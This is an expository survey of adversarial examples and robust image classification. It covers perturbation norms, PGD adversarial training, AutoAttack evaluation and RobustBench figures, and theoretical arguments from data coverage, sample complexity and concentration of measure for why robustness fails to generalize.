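# The curse of dimensionality and data scarcity as barriers to robust image classification

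## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and the two image datasets

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "frog". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network correctly labels a large collection of example pictures, called the training set. Developers then check the network on pictures kept out of training, called the test set. The network's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it labels correctly.

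A classifier can have high clean accuracy and still be easy to fool. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. An adversarial example is a valid input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier misclassifies it even though its true class is the same.

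The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that the network GoogLeNet classified correctly and computed, for each pixel value, which direction of change would increase the network's error. They then moved every value in that direction by 0.007 on the network's input scale, which is about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as reproduced in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), while a person notices no difference. The chosen changes all push the error up, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

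### Norms and the perturbation budget

The words "changed slightly" need a measure. To a computer, a colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), which run from 0 to 255 in the file and which researchers often rescale to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length that the attacker adds to the first. Two ways of measuring its size, called norms, dominate the field:

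$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, with one axis for every value in the image. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, adopted ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset and 4/255 for the larger ones of ImageNet, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

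Under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker may shift every value in the picture by up to eight brightness levels. Under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the attacker may shift one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by a little over two levels each. Shifting all 3,072 values by the full ℓ∞ limit produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 limit, so resistance to one kind of attack does not imply resistance to the other.

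A budget must also be small enough that the image keeps its true class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every value by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label. The usual budgets are far smaller. However, a rotated picture or one with shifted colours can look ordinary yet lie far outside these budgets. Croce and colleagues therefore treat resistance to small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

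### Adversarial training

Ordinary training picks the weights that make the average loss on the training images small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Adversarial training picks the weights that make the *worst-case* loss small. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and n training images x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; L(\theta,\; x_i+\delta_i,\; y_i)$$

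The inner maximization is an attack that finds, for each training image, the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most. The outer minimization is training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under this perturbation. Mądry and colleagues, who gave the method its present form, wrote the objective as an average over the distribution of all possible images. Nobody can compute that average, so in practice training minimizes the sum over the n available images, as Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) wrote it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

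Nor can anyone solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

Each step of the attack starts from the current version of the image, xᵗ, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and the attack moves every value in that direction by the same amount, α. The projection (Π in the formula) then returns any value more than ε from the original picture to that limit, and any value outside the valid range back into it. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started at a random point within ε of the original and took seven steps of size 2, with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. A pixel value that was originally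 120 could thus range from 112 to 128. If it stood at 127 and raising it would increase the loss, the step took it to 129 and the projection returned it to 128.

After the last step, the training procedure updates the weights on the perturbed images, as it would on ordinary ones. It then computes new perturbations for the next batch, because the old ones were computed for the old weights. Seven steps require seven extra gradient computations per update, so the method takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. Training against a one-step attack takes less. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with the fast gradient sign method, the single large step used in the panda attack. However, Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets, networks trained this way resisted only the narrow set of perturbations that the one-step method produces, and had no resistance to PGD.

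### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under *every* perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that calculating it exactly is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in general), even for a network with a single layer. Researchers therefore attack each test image and count the images on which no attack succeeds. Because a better attack might succeed on some of these images, the count gives an upper bound, and a robust accuracy of 60% "under PGD" means 60% or less. A certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within a given distance of one particular input changes the output, gives a lower bound.

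Attacks sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to a network's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020) describe one in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. When a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. When they divided the final scores of such a CIFAR-10 model by a constant, which does not change its decisions, the gradients reappeared and the measured robustness fell.

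Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that rescaling does not affect. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the network's outputs instead of using gradients. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that withstood the earlier ones. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers this way. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, and for 13 of the models it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

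RobustBench, the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, lists each model's clean accuracy, its robust accuracy at the fixed budget, and any lower robust accuracy found with a different attack. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image, because standard attacks tend to fail on these even when they are not robust. The listed robust accuracies are still only upper bounds. One model's developers had reported 52.4%, but AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered it to 7.4%.

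In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table listed an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top entry had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most of the evidence on robust image classification comes from two collections of labelled pictures.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
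| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 732 to 1,300 |
| Images for evaluation | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Usual size in pixels | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
| Numbers per image (ambient dimension) | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Usual ℓ∞ budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |

CIFAR-10 consists of thumbnails of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Krizhevsky explains in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that the images come from a larger collection of 80 million tiny images and that the classes do not overlap. For example, pickup trucks, which might count as either automobiles or trucks, appear in neither class.

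ImageNet-1K is the part of the much larger ImageNet collection used in an annual recognition contest, and it has not changed since 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organizers collected photographs by entering the class names into image search engines in several languages, then paid online workers to confirm what each picture showed. A manual check of 1,500 test images found five wrong labels. The classes are much more specific than those of CIFAR-10 and include 120 dog breeds. Because the organizers withhold the labels of the official test images, researchers usually report results on the 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class.

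The ambient dimension of a dataset is the number of values in one input, here width times height times three colours. Relative to this dimension, ImageNet is sparser than CIFAR-10, although it is the larger dataset. It has about 26 times as many training images, but each image has 49 times as many values and each class has only about a quarter as many images.

### The data manifold and the curse of dimensionality

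The ambient dimension of images, meaning the number of values needed to store one, overstates how much real pictures vary. A 32-by-32 grid of random colours looks like static and essentially never like a frog. Valid images make up a tiny part of the space of all pixel arrays, and researchers picture that part as a data manifold, a curved low-dimensional surface inside a high-dimensional space. The usual comparison is a crumpled sheet of paper in a room. Locating a point of the sheet in the room takes three coordinates, but an ant walking on the sheet can move in only two independent directions.

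The intrinsic dimension of the data manifold is the number of independent directions in which one can move along it. For photographs of a truck, these might include the angle of the camera, the position of the sun and the colour of the paint. Changing any one of them alters thousands of pixel values together.

The number of points needed to fill a space at a given spacing grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. If a line needs ten points, a square needs a hundred and a cube needs a thousand. Even a very large dataset may therefore cover the space of valid images sparsely if those images vary in many independent ways.

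### Robust on the training images, much less so on new ones

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to produce a network that fitted the training set almost perfectly, even with an attacker perturbing every image. Its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower than on training images. This difference is called the robust generalization gap. Clean accuracy on the same test images was about 87%, so the network could recognize new images fairly well, but its resistance to small changes did not carry over to them. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the same method reached a robust accuracy of around 90% with only a small gap, which suggests that the gap on CIFAR-10 does not come from adversarial training alone and depends partly on the data.

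Longer training eventually raises robust test error. Rice and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 passes over the training set. Its robust error on test images fell to 43.2% about halfway through and then rose to 51.4%, while its robust loss on the training images kept falling. Clean test error improved slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%. When they continued training an ImageNet model at a budget of 4/255, robust test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

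Adversarial training enforces robustness only at the training images, because the loss it minimizes is a sum over those images. Users also need the classifier to be robust on valid images outside that set. Robustness generalizes poorly to such images, whereas ordinary accuracy generalizes fairly well, even though ordinary training also minimizes a loss over only the training images.

In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) attribute this to gaps in the training data. They argue that the set of valid images is so large and complex that no practical training set comes close to covering it. Many test images fall in blind spots, regions with few or no training images nearby, where a network may be accurate without being robust. Another explanation is that high dimension alone is enough, because in many high-dimensional spaces nearly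 every point lies close to any set of non-negligible size, including the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. No amount of data would change that. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) raised a third possibility, that a large enough network can represent a robust classifier but training does not find it. The remedy would then be to change how networks learn.

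## The case that training images cover too little of the space of valid images

Adversarial training would be enough if every valid image were close to a training image of the same class. The coverage explanation starts from a count of how many training images that would take.

### How many images a covering takes

Suppose that valid images vary in k independent ways, each measured from 0 to 1, so that they fill a k-dimensional cube. Dividing each dimension into steps of length r cuts the cube into (1/r)ᵏ cells, and a training set needs at least that many images to have one in each cell. For k = 20, dividing each dimension into halves gives 2²⁰ cells, or about a million, and dividing it into quarters gives 4²⁰, or about a trillion. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would be enough to fill the coarser grid if they were spread evenly across its cells. Even then, a single cell could contain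 both a front view and a side view of a truck, because each cell spans half the range of viewing angles.

In practice, training images arrive more or less at random, so a more useful quantity is the distance from a new image to the nearest training image. If n images lie scattered evenly through the space, the expected number within distance r of a new image is proportional to n·rᵏ. The nearest one typically lies at about the distance where this expected number reaches one, which gives

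$$r_{\text{nearest}} \;\propto\; n^{-1/k}$$

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) derives the full distribution of nearest-neighbour distances by treating the number of images in any small region as a Poisson count. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) defines the intrinsic dimension k using the slope of a log-log plot of average nearest-neighbour distance against dataset size.

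For k = 20, a thousand times as much data multiplies the distance to the nearest training image by 1000^(−1/20), or about 0.71, a reduction of only 29%. Halving the distance takes 2²⁰ times as much data, which for CIFAR-10 means about 52 billion images instead of 50,000.

| Intrinsic dimension k | Cells at r = 1/2 | Cells at r = 1/4 | How much closer the nearest image comes with 1,000 times more data |
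|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 97% |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | 75% |
| 20 | 1 million | 1 trillion | 29% |
| 40 | 1 trillion | 10²⁴ | 16% |

The calculation simplifies a lot. Valid images cluster around common subjects and poses instead of filling a cube evenly, so a typical photograph has closer neighbours than the formula suggests, and an unusual one has more distant neighbours. Counting cells also understates how many training points are needed if closeness means straight-line distance, because two points in the same cell can be up to r√k apart. Bringing every point of the 20-dimensional cube within a straight-line distance of 1/2 of some training point takes at least 40 million training points, because it takes that many balls of radius 1/2 to match the cube's volume. A regular grid would need about ten trillion, according to the formula in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury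 and Hadfield-Menell, 2018).

Random sampling requires even more samples, because some regions stay empty by chance. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) estimates that having data in every ball of radius ε in d dimensions takes about log(1/ε)/εᵈ samples, and the convergence result it proves for adversarial training requires up to 1/ε³ᵈ. These corrections change the numbers enormously, but the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with dimension. The choice of k matters far more than these corrections. The value of 20 is only an illustration, since estimates of k for real images vary with the dataset and the method.

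Trained networks show some sign of behaving as the count predicts. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) starts from the observation that halving the size of the regions a model can tell apart takes 2ᵏ times the data. It predicts from this that, when data is the limiting factor, test loss falls as a power of the dataset size, with an exponent proportional to 1/k. However, this prediction concerns ordinary loss, and the coverage explanation must also account for why robustness suffers so much more.

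### Covering the surroundings of the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model each class as a k-dimensional surface in the d-dimensional space of pixel arrays. An attacker can start from any point on the surface and move up to ε away, so a robust classifier must be right at every point within ε of the surface. These points form a tube that has d dimensions even when k is small.

How dense must the training images be? Let ρ be the shortest distance from any valid image to a point midway between two classes. (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call the set of midway points the decision axis and ρ its reach.) A robust classifier exists for every budget ε smaller than ρ. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model adversarial training as a learner that labels everything within ρ of each training image correctly and may do anything elsewhere. They prove that this learner is right throughout the tube if every valid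 image lies within

$$\delta \le \rho - \varepsilon$$

of some training image. An attacked image lies at most ε from a valid image, which lies at most ρ − ε from a training image, so the attacked image is never more than ρ from a training image. The larger the budget, the denser the data must be.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image, needs only δ ≤ 2(ρ − ε). It can label an input correctly from further away, as long as every training image of another class is further away still. The factor of two in spacing matters because the number of images needed grows as the k-th power of the spacing ratio. For two flat, parallel surfaces, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that the ball-based learner needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training images as nearest neighbours. With k = 20 and a budget of ρ/2, their formula gives a ratio of about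 18,000.

Even this flatters adversarial training, which in practice uses balls of radius ε rather than ρ. The important quantity is then the codimension, d − k, the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that n training balls of radius ε fill at most roughly this fraction of the tube, where vol(M) is the k-dimensional volume of the surface:

$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\right)^{k/2} \frac{n\,\varepsilon^{k}}{\mathrm{vol}(M)}$$

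For k = 20 and CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the first factor is about 10⁻²⁷.

The reason is the shape of high-dimensional balls. A training ball reaches the edge of the tube directly above its training image, in the directions that lead off the surface, but at a distance s to the side it reaches only a height of √(ε² − s²). This loss hardly matters in three dimensions, but it matters in thousands because nearly all of a ball's volume then lies close to its outer edge. On a flat surface with the dimensions above, if a valid image is only a tenth of ε from a training image, the training ball contains about two ten-millionths, by volume, of the perturbations that lead straight off the surface at the valid image. Even that distance is far smaller than can be guaranteed with any real dataset. The number of training images needed to cover the surface depends only on k, but the number needed to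 cover the tube also grows with d, at least as fast as (d − k)^(k/2).

A network may do much better than its training guarantees. It need not change its answer just outside the ball around a training point, and most of the uncovered volume may be harmless. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore ran experiments on artificial data, where they could raise the codimension while keeping the surface well covered. One dataset consists of two flat squares, 20 units wide and 2 units apart, in a space whose dimension they increased. A grid of 450 training points put every point of the squares within 1 unit of a training point. They trained a network adversarially with a perturbation budget of 1 and tested it at the points farthest from the training data. Attacks succeeded at budgets below 1, and the budget they needed shrank as the codimension rose. Denser grids of 1,682 and 6,498 points helped, especially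 at low codimension. A nearest-neighbour classifier with the original 450 points withstood every attack.

This result partly supports the argument about the tube, because it shows that covering the manifold is not enough for adversarial training. But the nearest-neighbour classifier used the same data and did not fail, so the failure came from how the network generalised beyond the balls around its training points. That is closer to the rival view that robust classifiers exist but networks fail to learn them.

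In a second experiment, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks in the ordinary way on two densely sampled concentric circles and measured the direction of the perturbations that fooled them. In 501 dimensions, 93% of the perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. This result is less informative than it looks, because only one of the 501 dimensions runs along the circle at any point, so nearly any random direction would also be close to perpendicular. The two-dimensional result is more informative, because 88% of the perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular, compared with about 11% expected for random directions.

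Nearest neighbours does not readily solve the problem for real images either. An attack designed for this classifier fooled it. On MNIST, it kept 78% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on perturbations that reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to zero, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had computed those perturbations against the network. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) keeps the network but replaces the fixed balls with regions whose shape depends on where the other training points lie. It reports state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST but only competitive results on CIFAR-10.

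### Two clouds of points: a data cost without coverage

Robust learning can also need more data for a purely statistical reason. Schmidt and colleagues proved this in a simple, solvable model with two classes of points in d dimensions, one centred on a vector θ and the other on −θ. The entries of θ are about 1 in size, and each example is its class centre plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. They set σ to a small constant c times d^(1/4), so in high dimensions the noise in any single coordinate is much larger than the signal.

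One example is still enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The classifier uses the example as a list of weights w, with the signs flipped if the example belongs to the negative class. It multiplies each value of a new input by the matching weight, adds up the products and predicts the class from the sign of the total. The signal parts of the products all have the same sign and add up to about d in size. The noise parts have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving about σ²√d = c²d, which is smaller than the signal if c is small.

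The classifier is accurate on ordinary inputs because errors in thousands of weights cancel, but an attacker can choose a small perturbation for which they do not. Shifting every value by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Those weights are mostly noise of size σ, so the reduction is about ε·σ·d. It exceeds the signal once ε is larger than roughly 1/σ, a threshold that shrinks as the dimension grows.

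More data helps by making the individual weights better. Averaging n examples cuts the noise in each weight to σ/√n, and the attacker's gain falls below the signal once n exceeds about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove both that this many examples suffice, for budgets up to 1/4, and that no method can manage with many fewer:

$$\frac{c_1}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c_2$$

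For a fixed budget, robust accuracy thus needs on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, while ordinary accuracy needs one example. With d as the ambient dimension, √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, but these figures indicate only the rough scale because the constants are unknown.

The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, however much computing power it has, because the proof depends only on what the learner can infer from its examples. In the proof, θ is drawn at random and the learner sees n examples. Given those examples, a new positive input follows a Gaussian distribution centred on z, the learner's best estimate of θ, and a new negative input follows the same distribution centred on −z. If an attacker subtracts z from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones, the two distributions become identical, and no classifier can do better than random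 guessing.

The attack is within the budget as long as no entry of z exceeds ε. When there are few examples, z is small because they give little evidence about any single entry of θ. The largest entry of z grows roughly as √(n·log d)/σ, so the attack stays within the budget until n reaches about ε²σ²/log d. The same perturbation works against all learners, which may explain why adversarial examples that fool one network often also fool others.

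In Schmidt and colleagues' model, a linear classifier becomes robust without training examples that cover the space, although the result is often cited to support the coverage explanation. Two examples of the same class lie about σ√(2d) apart, and having √d training examples instead of one barely reduces the distance to the nearest. The classifier becomes robust because each example improves its estimate of the same d numbers. The number of examples it needs grows as the square root of the dimension, whereas the number needed to cover the space grows exponentially. The model shows that robustness can require more data than accuracy, which is a weaker claim than that valid images need close neighbours in the training set.

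The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on fine details of the data. In a second model, every value is either +1 or −1 and matches its class centre slightly more than half the time. Ordinary accuracy again takes one example, and linear classifiers again need on the order of √d examples to be robust against perturbations small enough for them to withstand at all. But a classifier that first rounds every value to the nearer of +1 and −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to become robust. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, which may explain why robustness on MNIST generalizes so well. When Schmidt and colleagues built a fixed thresholding layer into their MNIST networks, the networks needed far fewer training images. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

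They also measured how much more data robustness requires on real images by training on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 house-number photographs. For each subset, they recorded the best accuracy at each attack strength over several training budgets and network sizes, so that one badly tuned network would not distort the comparison. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, the only one large enough to show a plateau, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. These curves are consistent with any explanation in which robustness is harder to learn from examples, so we cannot use them to distinguish poor coverage from the need for more examples found in the Gaussian model.

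Schmidt and colleagues note that their lower bound might not apply to real images if the noise is smaller than in their model, or if the learner starts with knowledge about which classifiers are plausible. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 57 papers on how data affects robustness and found that most of the formal results rest on similarly simple distributions. The extra data may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into a part for wrong answers and a part for answers that change under perturbation. Measuring the second part requires no labels, and they found that unlabelled images improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

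### No extra cost in the worst case

A theorem from September 2026 seems to contradict this argument. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves that robustness increases the number of examples a learner needs by at most a constant factor. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a learner receives random examples and must, with high probability, produce a classifier with low error. The theory bounds the number of examples that suffice for any data distribution, given a class of classifiers fixed in advance, such as all linear ones.

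The answer depends on the VC dimension of the class, written v here. This is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, a learner reaches error η with failure probability p from a number of examples proportional to

$$\frac{v + \log(1/p)}{\eta}$$

Hanneke and Shaeiri showed that the same formula, with a different constant, holds for robust error, whatever perturbations the attacker is allowed to use. If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, η² replaces η and the learner's robust error comes within η of the best classifier's, as in ordinary learning. Slightly earlier, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) used a different method to prove the case where the class contains a perfectly robust classifier.

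Plain adversarial training does not achieve this rate. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) showed that for some classes with a VC dimension of 1, no learner that must output a member of the class can become robust, however many examples it gets. Adversarial training is such a learner, since it outputs a single network of the chosen design. The 2026 methods instead train many classifiers adversarially on random subsets of the data and combine their predictions by majority vote. Each classifier may misclassify some perturbed version of almost every image, but the perturbations that fool it differ from those that fool the others, so an attacker must find one perturbed image that half of the classifiers misclassify.

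Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof is a counting argument. They train a classifier on every subset of the training examples, so each example is in half of the subsets. For each example, they check whether the majority vote of the classifiers trained without it fails on some perturbation of it. If it does, at least half of those classifiers are wrong at the perturbed point, while every classifier trained with the example is right there. A classifier's pattern of errors therefore reveals which examples were left out of its training set. A class of low VC dimension can produce too few patterns to reveal much, so the vote fails on at most 60v examples, however many there are.

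This theorem is compatible with the √d lower bound because the two results make different comparisons. The PAC result compares the hardest distribution for ordinary learning with the hardest distribution for robust learning. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so either task takes on the order of d examples in the worst case. Schmidt and colleagues study one easy distribution, on which ordinary learning needs a single example and robust learning needs about √d, still far fewer than d. Robustness can therefore require many more examples on a particular distribution without raising the number needed in the worst case.

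*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) shows that well-separated data can lose its sample-size advantage when the classifier must be robust. The paper considers classes with a clear gap between them, so that some linear classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary error then falls as 1/n in the number of training examples n, regardless of the dimension d, because any boundary through the gap separates the classes. For some of these distributions, however, robust error falls no faster than d/n. The robust boundary must keep its distance from both classes, and finding its exact position takes examples close to the edge of the gap. If the gap is wider than the allowed perturbations require, the dependence on d vanishes.

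| Data, for linear classifiers in d dimensions | Examples for ordinary accuracy | Examples for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest distribution (PAC) | order of d | order of d |
| Two Gaussian clouds (Schmidt and colleagues) | 1 | order of √d, up to a log factor |
| Gap just wide enough for the budget (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | independent of d | order of d for some distributions |
| Gap with room to spare (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | independent of d | independent of d |

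The PAC theorem provides little direct assurance for image networks. A network that can fit 50,000 images under any labelling has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so the bound gives no guarantee for a training set the size of CIFAR-10. Voting also takes a lot of computation. Montasser proved that for some classes the number of adversarially trained classifiers must grow exponentially with v, no matter how much data is available. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest trying a version of the vote that takes less computation on real networks, to see whether it narrows the robust generalization gap. The theorem does rule out the general claim that robust learning always requires covering the space. If the class is simple enough and contains a robust classifier, the number of examples needed depends on the class and not on how many images there are to cover.

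### Generalizing without covering

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, found that in datasets with more than 100 dimensions, a new example almost never falls within the convex hull of the training set, which is the set of all weighted averages of training examples. Networks still label such images correctly without this coverage, so their accuracy cannot come from interpolating between training examples in this sense.

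Learned features are a likelier source. A network that has learned to detect wheels can use that detector on a red truck in the rain even if every truck in its training set was blue and dry. Suppose images vary in 20 ways but the class depends on only two combinations of them. At r = 1/4, a learner that finds those two combinations has 16 cells to fill, while one that treats every region separately has about a trillion. Convolutional networks have part of this built in, since they apply the same detectors at every position and so don't need training images of an object in each place. The covering count is a lower bound only for learners that use nothing about an image except its distance from the training images.

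The coverage explanation therefore needs a further premise, that robustness carries over through features less well than accuracy does. One reason to think so is that training images show how features should respond to the ways valid images differ, but contain no information about directions in which valid images never vary. A feature can react strongly to such a direction without reducing accuracy. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) proved a version of this for ordinarily trained two-layer networks in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. In these networks, a larger gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension does not hurt accuracy on new data, but it makes the network easier to fool with perturbations that lead off the manifold.

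Adversarial training supplies the missing information, but only around the training images. If a network learns from it to ignore those directions everywhere, it should be about as robust on test images far from all training images as on nearby ones. If it learns to ignore them only region by region, robust accuracy should fall as the distance to the nearest training image grows. Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern in their blind-spot study.

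## The case that high dimension alone makes adversarial examples unavoidable

No amount of training data would help if every possible classifier had errors close to almost every valid image. Several theorems from 2018 prove something similar for idealized data. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly all points lie close to any set of non-negligible size, such as the set of a classifier's errors.

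### Why almost every point on a sphere is close to an error

Suppose valid inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and a classifier gets a share μ of them wrong. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate of a random point has standard deviation 1/√n, and its distribution is nearly normal when n is large. If we call any point the north pole, a random point's height above the equator is one such coordinate. Almost the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever pole we choose.

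The errors could all be gathered into a cap around the north pole, to keep them away from most of the sphere. If the cap contains 1% of the surface, its edge is at the height that only 1% of points exceed, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, or 2.33/√n in n dimensions. In 500 dimensions this is 0.104. Half of all points, those north of the equator, are therefore within about 0.104 of an error, and 99% are within about twice that distance. By comparison, two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

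The cap is the best case for the classifier. An isoperimetric inequality, the high-dimensional relative of the fact that a circle has the shortest boundary for its area, shows that no other set of the same size has fewer points within a given distance of it. Scattering the errors in thousands of small patches would only bring them closer to more points. The typical distance from a valid input to the nearest error is therefore at most about

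$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ.

| Error rate μ | n = 500 | n = 3,072 (as in CIFAR-10) | n = 150,528 (as in ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.138 | 0.056 | 0.008 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 | 0.086 | 0.012 |

Lowering the error rate increases the distance very slowly. A classifier with 1% error would have to reduce its error rate to about one in 600,000 to double the distance.

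### What the theorems assume and prove

The formula comes from Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, often cited by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*. They trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that moved only along the inner sphere, so that the true class could not change, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found none. Across three network designs and several training set sizes, the errors were about as far away as the formula allows whenever the error rate was high enough to measure.

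More data can still help despite this result. A simpler network, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, learned the task perfectly when it received fresh points at every training step. When the same network had only a million training points, it got most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes wrong, although its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. The theorem ties adversarial examples to test error, and in this experiment enough data removed both.

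Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument from the sphere to every concentrated space. Let α(b) be the largest share of points that can lie further than b from a set containing at least half of the space. They proved that if a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b), more than half of all points lie within b of an error. Otherwise, the points further than b from every error would make up at least half of the space, and at most a share α(b) of the space could lie further than b from all of them. Since the errors make up a larger share than α(b), at least one error would lie within b of one of these points, which is a contradiction. Once the points near an error fill half of a concentrated space, a slightly larger distance covers nearly all of it.

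Many standard distributions are concentrated in this way, including Gaussians and uniform distributions over cubes in high dimensions. Any distribution with n independent components is also concentrated if distance is the number of components changed, so an attacker needs to change only about √n of them. This result doesn't cover images, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether images are concentrated.

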